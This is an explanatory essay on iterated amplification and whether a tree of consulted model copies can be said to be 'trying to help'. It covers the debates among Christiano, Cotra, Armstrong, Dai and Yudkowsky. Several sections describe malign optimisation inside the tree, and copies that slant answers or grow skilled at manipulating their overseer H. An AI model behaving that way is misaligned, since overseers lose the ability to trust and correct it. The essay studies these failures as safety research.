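# Deflationary functional readings of "trying to help" for composite systems

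## Consultation trees, intent alignment and the functional reading

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that no single person can do well, or even judge. The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed it from 2016 onwards. A person or a model answers a hard question by consulting many copies of a model, asking them easier questions and combining their answers. The whole system should be more capable than any of its members. Christiano's argument that it would also be safe depends on a claim about motive, that the system as a whole is still trying to help the person who uses it.

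"Trying" is a word for what people and some animals do, so applying it to a system of several thousand consulted copies requires explanation. The simplest explanation is the deflationary one, that a system which dependably gives helpful answers is trying to help and there is no further fact to discover. If that is right, engineers can test the safety claim directly. But the explanation may be too weak to support the argument. A system can give a harmful answer through honest error or because something inside it was working towards the harm, and a theory based only on answers may be unable to distinguish the two cases.

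### Trees, amplification and distillation

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the worked example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A model that imitates human judgement would reproduce human error, and evidence about each design's long-run performance would take ten years to arrive. So the person in charge splits the question into which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. A separate copy of the model answers each subquestion, and the person reads the answers and decides. The copy with the cost question may split it again into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and pass these to further copies, one of which may only look for comparable projects and estimate what they cost.

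A question-answering system forms a tree when each copy, human or model, may pass subquestions to further copies and combine their answers. Each copy is a node. The top node receives the original question, and a leaf is a node that consults no other copy.

Somebody in the transit tree has to decide how much money convenience is worth and which risks the city should accept, because no specification settles these questions. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that the method has no external measure of a good answer, and that the objective is implicit in how the human coordinates the copies. The aim of the tree as a whole is therefore not written down anywhere. Christiano and colleagues also argue that copies are easier to coordinate than employees, because each copy trains only to solve the problem in front of it, which removes the incentives, politics and conflicting preferences of a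 human organisation. This assumes that every node is concerned only with its own problem, and many of the ways a tree could go wrong involve a node for which that assumption is false.

The idealised tree is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans consulting HCH". In it, a person, Hugh, has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had the machine too. Hugh is then consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied such schemes, describes HCH as the limit of a series of trees, each allowing at most n calls to copies in total, as n grows without bound. Nobody can build HCH. Christiano proposed it in 2016 as the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. He thought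 it unclear whether versions that could be built would still reflect the person's judgement, because a more guarded Hugh makes a tree that is more likely to serve his interests but less able to do anything difficult.

Amplification is the step that makes a stronger system out of a weaker one. It combines a human expert H with several copies of the current model X to form a composite system, written Amplifyᴴ(X). H receives a question Q, thinks of a subquestion Q₁, gets the answer A₁ from X, repeats this k times, and then gives a final answer A. At the start of training X answers at random, so the composite is in effect H working alone. As X improves, H becomes a coordinator, and eventually copies of X may even choose the subquestions. The team need not be efficient, because X can learn from it even if ten copies working together do ten per cent better than one.

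Running a whole team for every question is slow, so the developers use distillation. They train X by supervised learning to predict the team's answers, until one quick call to X does roughly what the team did. They then use the improved X in the next round of amplification. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares this process to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network proposes moves, a slower search through possible continuations uses the network to find better ones, and the network is trained to predict the search's result directly. Go also has a final score to check this process against, whereas the only standard in iterated amplification is the one implicit in H's coordination.

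Christiano and colleagues ran the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written algorithm in place of H. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm, depending on the task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. The loop therefore works mechanically, but by their own account the experiments give no evidence on whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the idea as being in its very early stages. Tasks like these also could not reveal anything about motive, because finding a distance in a graph offers little occasion for good or ill will.

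X learns from pairs of questions and final answers. The division into subquestions is, in their words, "discarded as an artifact of training", and the procedure X learns will generally not mirror it. The tree's inner workings therefore affect its successor only to the extent that they showed in the answers.

According to Cotra, distillation must produce a faster agent that behaves as the overseer would have, without introducing "misaligned optimization" or losing important parts of what the overseer values. Amplification must call the agent many times, also without introducing misaligned optimisation. If both conditions hold, each generation passes the good property to the next. The safety argument depends on this inductive step, which requires a property definite enough to pass on.

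### What Christiano means by "aligned"

Christiano calls the property intent alignment. His *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Writers on AI safety were still linking to it in September 2026. Christiano gave the same definition in a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast. There he described the stereotypical bad case as a system at cross purposes with humanity, and thought "bad employee" was not a bad metaphor for it.

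In the 2018 essay, Christiano instead describes a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants, and says that building an AI with an analogous relation to H would solve the alignment problem. The assistant may still misunderstand an instruction or be mistaken about what H wants at a given moment. They may not realize that an action has a side effect, or that H would consider the side effect bad. They may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, which could do as much damage as a betrayal. The assistant is still aligned despite these errors, because Christiano uses the word to describe their motives, not their knowledge or ability. Teaching the assistant more about H would make them better at helping without making them more aligned.

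Christiano adds that the definition holds *de dicto*, not *de re*. Suppose A believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, when H in fact prefers oranges. Read *de re*, "A is trying to do what H wants" is false, because A is trying to buy apples and H does not want that. Read *de dicto*, the sentence is true, because A is buying apples under the description "what H wants". Christiano calls A aligned in this case. When deciding whether to ask H, an aligned A weighs how much the choice of fruit matters to H, how sure it is of its guess and how annoying the question would be, and it can misjudge that as well.

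Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise" and hopes that some more exact concept lies behind it. It is imprecise partly because it is unclear how to apply "intention", "incentive" or "motive" to an AI system, and he finds "what H wants" more problematic still. He considers identifying a machine-learning system's incentives with the objective that its training optimised, but rejects the idea by analogy with evolution. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that a human has an incentive to maximise it. The question of alignment may also make no sense for an assistant too limited to recognise H or communicate with H. Christiano's examples are all single assistants, human or artificial, and a consultation tree is a stranger candidate for having intentions than any of them.

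### Benign and malign

Before settling on "aligned", Christiano used the words "malign" and "benign". In an exchange of comments about his research programme, he explained that "malign" just means "actively optimizing for something bad". A benign system is one that is not doing that. He acknowledged that a benign AI could still blow up the world through insufficient competence. He also remarked that a window is benign, though it does not protect a person from seeing something that drives them mad.

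"Benign" and "aligned" are different properties, as the window example shows. A window is not trying to help anyone, but it is benign because it has no aims, which may be why Christiano prefers that word for systems too incoherent to have a single aim. A tree could be benign in this sense, with no part of it trying to cause harm, and still fall short of the assistant who is trying their hardest. Christiano treated it as an open question whether "benign" makes sense as an abstraction.

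His critic in that exchange objected that an AI that leads its user to false philosophical conclusions, especially about the user's own values, is surely not benign, whatever it was aiming at. Christiano answered that he wants to call the AI benign if it is trying to carry out deliberation in the way the user would prefer, and that deliberation may go wrong with or without AI. His answer is consistent, but it depends heavily on being able to tell what the AI was trying to do.

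These definitions separate two kinds of harmful output. A benign mistake comes from a system in which nothing is optimising for something bad, while a malign failure comes from active optimisation for something bad. Iterated amplification is a defence against malign failure only. When a draft of *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) listed avoiding catastrophic mistakes among the method's aims, Christiano commented that the method is meant "just to avoid intentional catastrophic actions". For benign mistakes, he proposes either making the AI more competent or keeping it away from jobs where its failures would be catastrophic, as one would with a well-meaning human assistant. Making a malign system more competent is a poor remedy, because it would get better at achieving the bad outcome it is optimising for. An operator therefore needs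 to know which kind of failure has occurred to decide whether to train the system further or shut it down.

### "Deflationary" and "functional"

In philosophy, to be deflationary about something is to hold that it amounts to less than people suppose. For example, a deflationist about truth thinks that calling a sentence true adds almost nothing to asserting it. A deflationist about trying thinks that once we know the relevant facts about what a system does, there is no further question about whether it is *really* trying.

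A functional account identifies a mental state by what it does rather than by what it feels like or consists of. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is usually treated as the forerunner of such accounts. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck, rather than to report a hidden event inside it. Ryle thought that much of our talk about minds works the same way. To call a man vain, for example, is to say how he tends to behave when the conversation turns to himself. On this view, trying to help is a disposition that a thing with no inner life can have.

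In papers from 1966 onwards, David Lewis argued that a mental state is whatever occupies a certain causal role, with typical causes, effects and connections to other states. His example was a combination lock for a bicycle chain. Being unlocked is the state that results from dialling the right combination and that lets the lock open when someone pulls it. In a given lock, that state is a particular alignment of slotted discs. On this kind of account, two systems with the same outward behaviour can differ mentally, because different internal processes may connect the causes to the effects.

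Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent and working out what it would do, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Dennett held that where this strategy works reliably and well, there is no deeper fact about whether the thing has beliefs and desires.

A functional reading of "trying to help" is any account on which trying consists in what a system does, would do or is organised to do, with no further mental fact required. There are at least four such readings. Ryle, Lewis and Dennett disagree about what counts as "what a system does", and their disagreement also applies to consultation trees.

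### Four functional readings

The most deflationary reading is the output reading, on which trying to help means being disposed to give helpful outputs on the inputs one expects the system to meet. It applies to a person, a tree and a distilled model on the same terms, and testing can support or refute it. It also fits distillation, since X learns only from answers. Its weak point is the apple-buyer, who was trying to help but whose output was unhelpful. Helpfulness mixes motive with competence, and Christiano introduced his definition to separate them. A defender can allow for a tolerable rate of error, but then needs another criterion for which errors are tolerable.

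The counterfactual reading also covers how the outputs would change if facts, instructions or opportunities were different. This is probably the least that Christiano's *de dicto* clause requires. Two assistants might both buy apples today for different reasons. One who buys them because they think H wants apples would switch to oranges on learning that H wants those instead. One with a secret commission from the orchard would keep buying apples, or would switch only while H was looking. Ryle's dispositions were already conditional in this way, and the output reading keeps only the conditionals about circumstances that somebody expects.

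The structural reading takes into account how the system produces its outputs, for instance whether some part of it selects answers for an end of its own. This reading is the closest to Lewis. It is also the closest to the wording of "malign", because "actively optimizing" looks like a description of a process. But it is hard to apply, because someone has to find the part and show what it is selecting for in a tree with very many nodes. After distillation the nodes are gone, and the search has to start again inside a neural network whose organisation bears no particular relation to the tree's.

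On the design-purpose reading, a system is trying to do what its makers built it to do, or what a selection process favoured it for doing. This reading easily accounts for error, since a heart that pumps badly is still for pumping blood. Christiano's point about reproductive fitness counts against the appeal to selection. A defender can rely on the makers' purpose alone, which need not match the training objective, but then a system's aims depend on facts about its makers.

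The transit tree example can distinguish all four. Suppose the city now asks the tree which buses to buy, and one manufacturer, Alder, wants the contract.

In the first version, a leaf that estimates costs picks whichever defensible estimate favours Alder. Alder's buses happen to be the best value this year, so the city gets good advice, but the tree would have recommended them even if Alder had doubled its prices. The second version has the same leaf, plus a checking node that always removes the slant, and would do so even if Alder doubled its prices. In the third, every node compares the buses honestly, but only because Alder commissioned the tree to win orders and its engineers botched the job. The fourth has honest nodes and an honest commission, but the city's ridership figures overstate demand, so the tree recommends large Alder buses that the city does not need. With correct figures,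 it would have recommended small buses from another maker.

| Version of the tree | Output | Counterfactual | Structural | Design-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted leaf, Alder the best value this year | trying to help | not | not | trying to help |
| Slanted leaf, checking node removes the slant | trying to help | trying to help | not | trying to help |
| Honest nodes, commissioned by Alder to win orders | trying to help | trying to help | trying to help | not |
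| Honest nodes, wrong ridership figures | not | trying to help | trying to help | trying to help |

The structural verdict on the second tree is the entry most open to dispute. One could say that the tree as a whole is trying to help even though one of its leaves is not, just as an honest firm may employ a crook and audit him well. How far a part's aims belong to the whole is a problem for any structural account of a composite system.

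In a different year, Alder's buses are poor value, but the first and fourth trees both recommend them and the city overpays. On the output reading, both trees get the same verdict because they make the same recommendation. Yet the first has made a benign mistake, while the fourth has produced a malign failure, if steering public money to Alder counts as bad. Their errors over many purchases may not distinguish them either, because bad ridership figures can favour Alder as consistently as a slanted leaf does. The city should correct the figures in the first case and find the slanted leaf in the second.

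With a human assistant, we would look to what the assistant had in mind to distinguish a mistake from a malign failure. The transit tree has no obvious equivalent. Its leaves may have minds, if they are people, but a leaf that prices bus maintenance may not know what the answer is for, and the top node receives only summaries. If a tree has no mind of its own, does the claim that it is trying to help mean anything beyond the output reading, and can we use that reading to distinguish the two kinds of failure?

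## A personal assistant enlarged by copies of itself

The safety argument for amplification relies on the idea of trying at one particular step. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* makes this step easy to find by working through an example in which a developer wants to build a superhuman personal assistant.

Cotra starts from a trade-off between two ways of training an AI system. The developer could reward the system according to how satisfied people are with the eventual results, and let it discover strategies that no human has thought of. But nobody can write down everything that people care about, so the system would optimise a proxy, and getting the best score on an almost correct proxy could still be disastrous. The developer could instead train the system to imitate a human expert. That lowers the risk, because the system stays within the range of what humans already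 do, but it also yields an assistant no better than the human. The scheme is meant to exceed human ability using only the cautious kind of training.

A human overseer, H, first trains a model, A[0], to do an assistant's work the way H would, following instructions in English, writing emails, and putting together a meeting schedule. Cotra assumes imitation learning much more powerful than any that existed when she wrote, enough to bring A[0] nearly to human level. A[0] can't do anything that H can't, but it runs faster, and H can run many copies at once. So H has one copy find a time for the client's recurring team meetings, another choose the client's lunch, and a third balance the client's personal budget, and then combines the results. Cotra calls this larger system Amplify(H, A[0]). It makes much better decisions than A[0] alone but takes more computation to run.

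The developer then trains a new model, A[1], to reproduce quickly what Amplify(H, A[0]) does. H then works with copies of A[1], and that team oversees the training of A[2]. H is the same human in every round, and only the model changes.

### The argument as an induction

Let P be whatever property the scheme is supposed to hand down from one model to the next. The argument then has this form:

- Base case: H has P, and so does A[0], which imitates H.
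- Amplification step: if A[t] has P, then Amplify(H, A[t]) has P.
- Distillation step: if Amplify(H, A[t]) has P, then A[t+1] has P.
- Conclusion: A[t] has P for every t.

Cotra also lists the condition that some humans can solve any problem given enough time and enough equally intelligent assistants. This condition affects how capable the system can become but is not part of the induction. The argument also needs a safety premise, that people can safely rely on a system with P, which is easy to miss when P is called "aligned". The induction is valid for any P, so the difficulty is finding a P that makes all the premises true at once.

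Cotra writes that "we can hope" amplification preserves alignment, because every copy still makes its own decisions "just as a human personal assistant would". This reasoning may not hold for every version of the scheme. A commenter on her post thought it misleading to assume a near-human A[0], and reported that Christiano had said he would probably correct it. A much weaker early model does not act as a human assistant would, so its good behaviour needs some other explanation.

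Even with a near-human A[0], the argument moves from a claim about the copies to a conclusion about the team. The copy that chooses lunch is trying to do just that, not to run the client's affairs well. So "trying to help" has to be something a team can do through many small, separate efforts, even if none of its members is trying to run the client's affairs well.

In the first round H can supply what is missing, because H wants to help the client, and a person who uses a calculator and a diary is still trying. The team's trying is just H's trying, with better tools. This reading works as long as H can understand and weigh what the copies report. Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, compares a later H to a king with all-seeing ministers. By then the problems are far beyond H, who has to rely on the copies to summarise the information and predict what each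 policy would do. Whoever writes the summaries can steer H to almost any decision through their choice of words. A bias shared by all the copies has the same effect, even if none of them lies or conspires. The trained model that the client finally uses also does not include H.

### Helpful outputs as the property

On the output reading, P depends on how often the system gives helpful answers to the questions people expect to ask it. This makes the base case testable and the safety premise nearly tautological, but it creates a problem at the amplification step.

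Suppose that each node answers well 99% of the time when the answers it receives are good. Suppose also that errors are independent, and that any error anywhere in the tree ruins the final answer. A tree of n nodes then gives a helpful answer with probability 0.99ⁿ. If H always consults two copies, each round slightly more than doubles the tree, since A[t+1] has to reproduce one H and two copies of A[t]. With hₜ for the probability that A[t] answers well, and perfect distillation,

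h₀ = 0.99 and hₜ₊₁ = 0.99 × hₜ²,

so that hₜ = 0.99 raised to the power 2ᵗ⁺¹ − 1.

| Model | Nodes it stands in for | Chance of a helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| A[0] | 1 | 99% |
| A[1] | 3 | 97% |
| A[2] | 7 | 93% |
| A[4] | 31 | 73% |
| A[6] | 127 | 28% |
| A[9] | 1,023 | 0.003% |

An assistant that starts out wrong 1% of the time is wrong nearly three-quarters of the time after six rounds. For the tree of 127 nodes to be right 99% of the time, each node could make only about one error in 12,600 answers, and every further round would halve the allowed error rate.

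These assumptions are harsh, since most errors in a real team would do limited damage. A badly chosen lunch, for example, does not spoil the budget. If only one error in ten ruins the final answer, the tree of 127 nodes gives a helpful answer 88% of the time, but the tree of 1,023 nodes does so only 36% of the time. The milder assumption therefore gives the developer between three and four extra rounds. Checking, such as majority voting among copies whose errors are independent, can add more. The amplification step may then hold, but because of the checking rather than for Cotra's reason, which is that each copy acts as a human assistant would.

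Christiano described a version of this problem in a 2017 outline of the induction, where he noted that an agent may be benign only with high probability and that the chance of failure may grow exponentially from round to round. He called the task of reducing that chance "reliability amplification". According to a textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, this technique makes mistakes extremely rare, "thus making the AI more aligned". This is an everyday use of the output reading. In his own statement of the problem, Christiano instead measures how far a system is from some benign policy and treats the remainder as an adversary. Mistakes made by a benign policy don't add to that distance, however frequent they are.

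Armstrong found a second fault in the amplification step, which would remain even if every node were perfect. He argues that a system's alignment nearly always depends on its tasks and powers. For example, a spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it cannot influence which messages people send. Let T[n] be the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] the policies open to it. Armstrong accepts that some procedure could probably make A[n+1] as well aligned as A[n] on the old tasks, T[n], if it were limited to the old policies, P[n]. But the developer built A[n+1] to do more, and needs it to be aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1]. This objection applies to the output reading because that reading defines trying by the inputs that people expect, and those inputs change in every round. An assistant's reliable help with lunch and meetings is not evidence that it will be helpful when advising on a merger.

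After a later discussion, Armstrong reported that Christiano had a stronger property in mind. An aligned agent, in this sense, takes no unaligned actions and assesses the decisions of its more capable successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's own tendency to preserve it. Armstrong agreed that this property can pass through the induction, though he found it far less intuitive than being "nice". A record of helpful answers would fall well short of establishing that an agent has this property.

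### A motive as the property

In a comment on Armstrong's post, the cryptographer Wei Dai pointed out that Cotra's summary omits the idea Christiano relies on most. Each model is supposed, roughly, to be "trying to be helpful to the user" while leaving that person in control, rather than to inherit a set of values. Christiano calls this corrigibility. In *Universality and security amplification*, he says that for a system that converses by text, this means being honest, volunteering helpful information, following instructions and otherwise cooperating with the person it is talking to. If many copies of himself worked on a problem together, he would expect each to make "an honest effort to help the group accomplish its goal", and to help the group notice and correct its mistakes.

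If this is P, the table above is no longer persuasive. A copy that books the meeting for the wrong hour was still trying to book the right one, and so were the other 126 copies. Mistakes don't count against the property, however many the copies in the tree make.

Lapses of motive do count, and they accumulate as copies are added, just as lapses in helpfulness do, though they start out much rarer. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. In a tree of 127 copies, each working for a day, at least one would have the urge on about one day in 7,900. In a tree of a million copies, at least one would have it on 63% of days. Christiano thinks redundancy can deal with such rare lapses, because the other copies are very unlikely to have the urge at the same time.

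Christiano worries more about inputs that would corrupt every copy at once, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. He proposes to break each question into pieces simpler than the simplest argument that could turn a copy, so that no copy ever sees such an argument. But some abilities are lost when the work is divided this way. If no translator may look at a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds of division the tree of copies may have no knowledge of French left and only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss. On the output reading, his proposal makes the tree less inclined to help, while on the motivational reading it makes the tree's wish to help more secure but somewhat reduces its ability.

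A motive, unlike an error rate, might even repair itself from round to round. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Christiano's argument for this. An agent will generally prefer to build other agents that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted copy of the overseer's preferences, the distortion tends to persist or grow. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences, even if it does not yet share them perfectly itself. Christiano compares this to a broad basin, in which an agent that starts roughly right tends to become more so. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes this, at least for the older idea of corrigibility as a built-in willingness to accept correction. It argues that nothing pulls such an agent towards being corrigible, and that although its other properties may improve,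 this happens only because engineers can keep working on them.

The induction can also pass on a motive only if the tree as a whole has one, and good motives in its members do not guarantee that. Christiano concedes that "even if every individual behaves corrigibly, the group need not behave corrigibly." Suppose H's team asks one copy what the client wants and gets back a description of the client's values. It then asks another copy which course of action is best according to that description. Both questions are innocent, and both copies answer in good faith. But the team is now optimising a written description that may be wrong, with no provision for the client to object. Christiano thinks H would need to know which kinds of optimisation have this effect and avoid them, and that being sensible is not enough. He calls this an important open problem.

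### The dilemma

If P guarantees that a system's outputs are helpful at some fixed rate, the amplification step is false for a growing tree of fallible nodes, unless checking improves as fast as the tree grows. Without that guarantee, the amplification step may be true, but the conclusion that every A[t] has P does not imply that any A[t] helps anybody.

| Premise | P is a rate of helpful outputs | P is a motive to help |
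|---|---|---|
| Base case | can be tested | plausible for a well-chosen human |
| Amplification step | fails as errors accumulate | survives errors, but the tree needs a motive |
| Distillation step | training aims at it directly | matching answers does not secure it |
| Safety premise | nearly true by definition | rules out malign failure only |

On the output reading, we must therefore either give up the amplification step or rebuild it on error correction. If P is instead a motive, we must give up the strong form of the safety premise and can promise only that the tree will not be working against its user. Christiano would not regard this as much of a concession, since he aimed only at preventing intentional harm. His greater difficulty is explaining what it means for the tree to have a motive, which a purely output-based account cannot do without bringing back the decay.

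The distillation row supports the opposite conclusion. A[t+1] learns from the team's answers, so a developer can measure how well distillation preserved those answers but can only hope that it also preserved the motive. Cotra requires the training to be narrow enough to introduce no new behaviours, which is also a requirement about what the model does.

The counterfactual reading, which concerns how the outputs would change if the facts or instructions changed, also decays as the tree grows, but more slowly. Suppose the client develops a nut allergy and tells the copy that orders lunch. In the tree of 127 nodes, the news has to pass through at most seven nodes on its way to the top. If each passes it on correctly 99% of the time, the final plan takes account of it 93% of the time, whereas the whole tree is free of error only 28% of the time. So responsiveness falls with the depth of the tree,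 while helpfulness falls with its size. However, many changes in the client's circumstances would affect dozens of nodes at once.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on composition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the amplification step most forcefully, in a 2018 critique to which Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a human would be as well aligned as the human, and considered this the most interesting idea in the scheme. But he argued that no trained copy will be exact, so the next model will be an inexact imitation of a team of inexact imitations, and so on with each further step. He asked how quickly the guarantee of alignment disappears as the copies become less exact.

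Yudkowsky answered that it depends on the kind of departure. He would largely trust a copy if people knew for certain that it behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. He would not trust it at all if people knew only that a human judge could not tell it from a person, because it could have any property that a human judge fails to notice. He illustrated this with a program that solves Rubik's Cubes but also manipulates the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. It is easy to test whether a program solves the cube, but much harder to establish that whatever produced the program was optimising only for that.

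Yudkowsky also did not think that perfect copies would settle the matter. Christiano had once described to him a version of the tree in which people live for one day and pass one another's phone numbers around, and nobody has any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the slips of paper he passes out of the room are in good Chinese. Searle took the man's ignorance to show that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room might well understand it, in which case the man is "powerless to express their own taste in restaurant orders". A node's goodwill can affect only what the node understands, so if the tree understands things that none of its nodes do, the nodes' goodwill has no obvious way to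 affect those things.

Christiano agreed that good parts do not make a good whole, and said he had never argued otherwise. He thought systems become unaligned because of "specific optimization pressures in the system". He therefore wanted to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that improves their abilities without introducing any such optimisation, and repeat the process. Imperfect copies would "mess up all over the place", but he aimed to design the system so that their being much less intelligent would not break alignment.

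One summary of the exchange reduced this to the claim that there is no optimisation pressure to be unaligned. A hostile reader found that absurd, because even ordinary people who work for others have interests of their own. Christiano replied that removing the pressure was his goal and that he had never claimed to have achieved it. He also thought the comparison with employees was unfair, since humans have an evolutionary history of self-interest. He listed several sources of pressure he still took seriously, including patterns of thought that spread through the tree because they are good at spreading.

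His reply is about structure. A tree could give bad answers most of the time without containing any harmful optimisation, or give excellent answers for years while containing some. Checking whether Christiano has succeeded would therefore require finding out how the tree selects its answers, however many good answers it had given. Cotra's two conditions are also about structure, since both forbid "misaligned optimization" and neither mentions a success rate. So the people who set out the safety argument were not using the output reading, even though training and testing can use only outputs.

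The reply also changes what Yudkowsky has to show. Random deviations in the copies make the tree worse at its job, and they add up to something like the table of decaying percentages. They become dangerous in the way he fears if something in the system favours deviations that serve a particular end. This seems a reasonable answer to the worry about deviations as such, but it leaves open whether anyone can prevent such favouritism. Armstrong describes how H could introduce it by accident. To save time, H asks several copies for a plan, each with a different starting point, and stops them all as soon as one produces a plan that H likes. Distillation then trains the next model to produce, as quickly as possible, plans that H will accept. Armstrong expects that after a few more rounds the models would be extremely good at manipulating H.

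Another problem is that the absence of harmful optimisation makes the tree benign only in the way a window is, whereas Cotra's client wanted an assistant. To show that the tree is trying to help the client, Christiano also needs a positive account of what it is doing, and his reply to Yudkowsky does not contain one.

The two men did not settle the question by experiment, although Christiano suggested finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and testing those. In 2020, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* reported that many people considered amplification the most complete agenda in AI safety. By 2025 and 2026, it was mainly a source of ideas for other work, and few people were developing it as a complete recipe for safe AI. Distillation, for instance, now has a nearly opposite use. Cotra needed it to preserve a good motive.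 Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers training a new model on the outputs of a powerful model that its developers suspect is seriously misaligned, in the hope of keeping the abilities and losing the misalignment. It rates such techniques as mildly to moderately promising.

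## A well-meaning human who consults a dangerous oracle

Wei Dai devised a case that combines a good motive and a bad optimiser in one system. He posted it in the comments under Christiano's essay defining alignment, where he, Christiano and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah tried over several exchanges to explain what goes wrong in it. The case has only two parts, so it is easier to think about than a tree with a thousand nodes.

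Shah had praised the essay for dividing the work of building safe AI into two parts, first building a system that is trying to do what people want and then making it competent enough to succeed. He preferred this to an older division, in which engineers first define the behaviour they want, for instance with a utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is), and then work out how to obtain it. He considered motivation the urgent part because a well-motivated system, though it would still make mistakes, would be much less likely to cause human extinction.

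Dai doubted that the problem can be split into motivation and competence. Suppose somebody solves the motivation half by building a perfect imitation of a person who really wants to help H. The imitation is only as capable as that person, and there is no clear way to add competence from elsewhere. To show that the trouble was conceptual as well as practical, Dai imagined adding competence by letting the imitation consult a superintelligent oracle, a machine that answers questions. The imitation is not very careful, and in most possible futures it asks an unsafe question that causes the oracle to optimise for something bad, and the world ends. Dai asked whether this was a failure of motivation, competence, or both.

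The answer affects what researchers work on. Shah hoped to solve motivation first and leave competence for later, so if the oracle disaster is a failure of competence, preventing it can wait. Dai had already complained that this division makes some crucial problems look less important by classifying them as problems of competence.

### Competence, motivation or neither

Shah first answered that this was "pretty clearly" a failure of competence. The imitation would presumably say that it did not want the world destroyed, and it presumably had not predicted that its question would have that result. It wanted the right outcome but had a false belief, like a human assistant who makes an honest mistake.

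Dai replied that motivation had failed too, because once the oracle began its malign optimisation, the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what H wanted. He wondered whether Shah was counting only the top-level optimiser, so that nothing further down could ever be a failure of motivation. That rule would exclude inner alignment, the problem of a trained system that pursues an aim its designers did not choose. Dai also thought that if safety researchers worked out in advance which questions the oracle could answer without optimising for anything bad, it would be really counterintuitive to deny that their work helped to solve the motivation problem for the combined system.

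Shah then realised that he had been talking about the imitation alone, while Dai had been talking about the imitation and the oracle together. Shah said that the combination looked like a system of several agents and that he would not apply single-agent reasoning to it. If Dai insisted, he would say that it failed on motivation, mostly because it did not really have a single motivation. He kept his view of the imitation, so on the test he gave the answer that Dai had found counterintuitive, which was that the imitation had been aligned all along and that the researchers' findings would make it more competent.

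Dai had not expected this, because HCH is also a system of several agents. Its top node is a human with access to a superhuman oracle, much like the imitation in his example, except that the oracle is made of more humans. Given unlimited computation and training data, iterated amplification should converge to HCH. So if talk of motivation does not apply to systems of several agents, it does not apply to iterated amplification, and neither does the safety argument that depends on it. Dai was fairly sure that Christiano would disagree with Shah.

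Christiano disagreed. He thought that if the idea of trying to do something is useful at all, it is no less useful for a system of many agents than for a single one. He also denied that the idea is always easy to apply to a single agent. AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. On paper it is about as unified as an agent can be, but Christiano thought even AIXI does not seem to be trying to do just one thing. It can put considerable optimisation power into things other than reward, even when it seems to "know" that its actions will not lead to reward. One could call this optimising for the right thing and messing up, but he was not convinced that the distinction was very useful.

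Dai asked Christiano to apply this to the oracle. He asked whether the system was trying to do what H wants and also something else, and whether it was aligned throughout, only some of the time, or aligned and unaligned at once. Christiano answered that the oracle is not aligned when someone asks it a question that causes malign optimisation, and that the human and oracle together are "not aligned in situations where the human would pose such questions".

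### Alignment in a situation

Dai took this to mean that the system was aligned while the imitation was deciding what to ask, but became unaligned, through its own incompetence, when the oracle started working on the unsafe question. If so, ignorance can reduce a system's alignment, whereas Christiano says in his essay that alignment is about motives and that knowledge does not change it.

The two claims can be reconciled because they concern systems with different boundaries. In his essay, Christiano allows that an aligned assistant might build an unaligned AI by mistake. Most people would still call that assistant well-meaning, because they draw the boundary around the assistant and treat the AI as separate. If the boundary encloses both, the larger system contains something working against H, which the assistant let in through ignorance. Dai's imitation is such an assistant, and the oracle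 is inside the boundary from the start. In a consultation tree, the user receives only what the whole tree produces, so it is hard to justify drawing the boundary around the top node alone.

Christiano's wording also differs slightly from Dai's paraphrase. Dai dates the failure from when the oracle starts work. Christiano writes "would pose", so a situation may count against the system before anyone has asked the oracle anything. Christiano's wording is more useful to an operator, who wants to know in advance which situations to avoid.

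If alignment belongs to a system in a situation, Dai then asked, when can anyone call an AI itself aligned, or call the alignment problem solved? He suggested that it might be when people can reasonably expect to keep the AI out of situations where its alignment fails, for some reasonable amount of time. Armstrong's objection to the inductive argument applies here too, because the range of safe situations would have to grow as the models took on harder work.

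Christiano had already proposed one way to measure such a range, in *Universality and security amplification*. He imagines a process that generates questions at random, and writes µ(Q) for the probability that it produces the question Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so a question that turns up once in 100 million tries has a complexity of about 27 bits, taking the logarithm to base 2. An "attack" is a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. The simplest attack on an agent sets a limit, and below that limit the agent can be relied on to cooperate.

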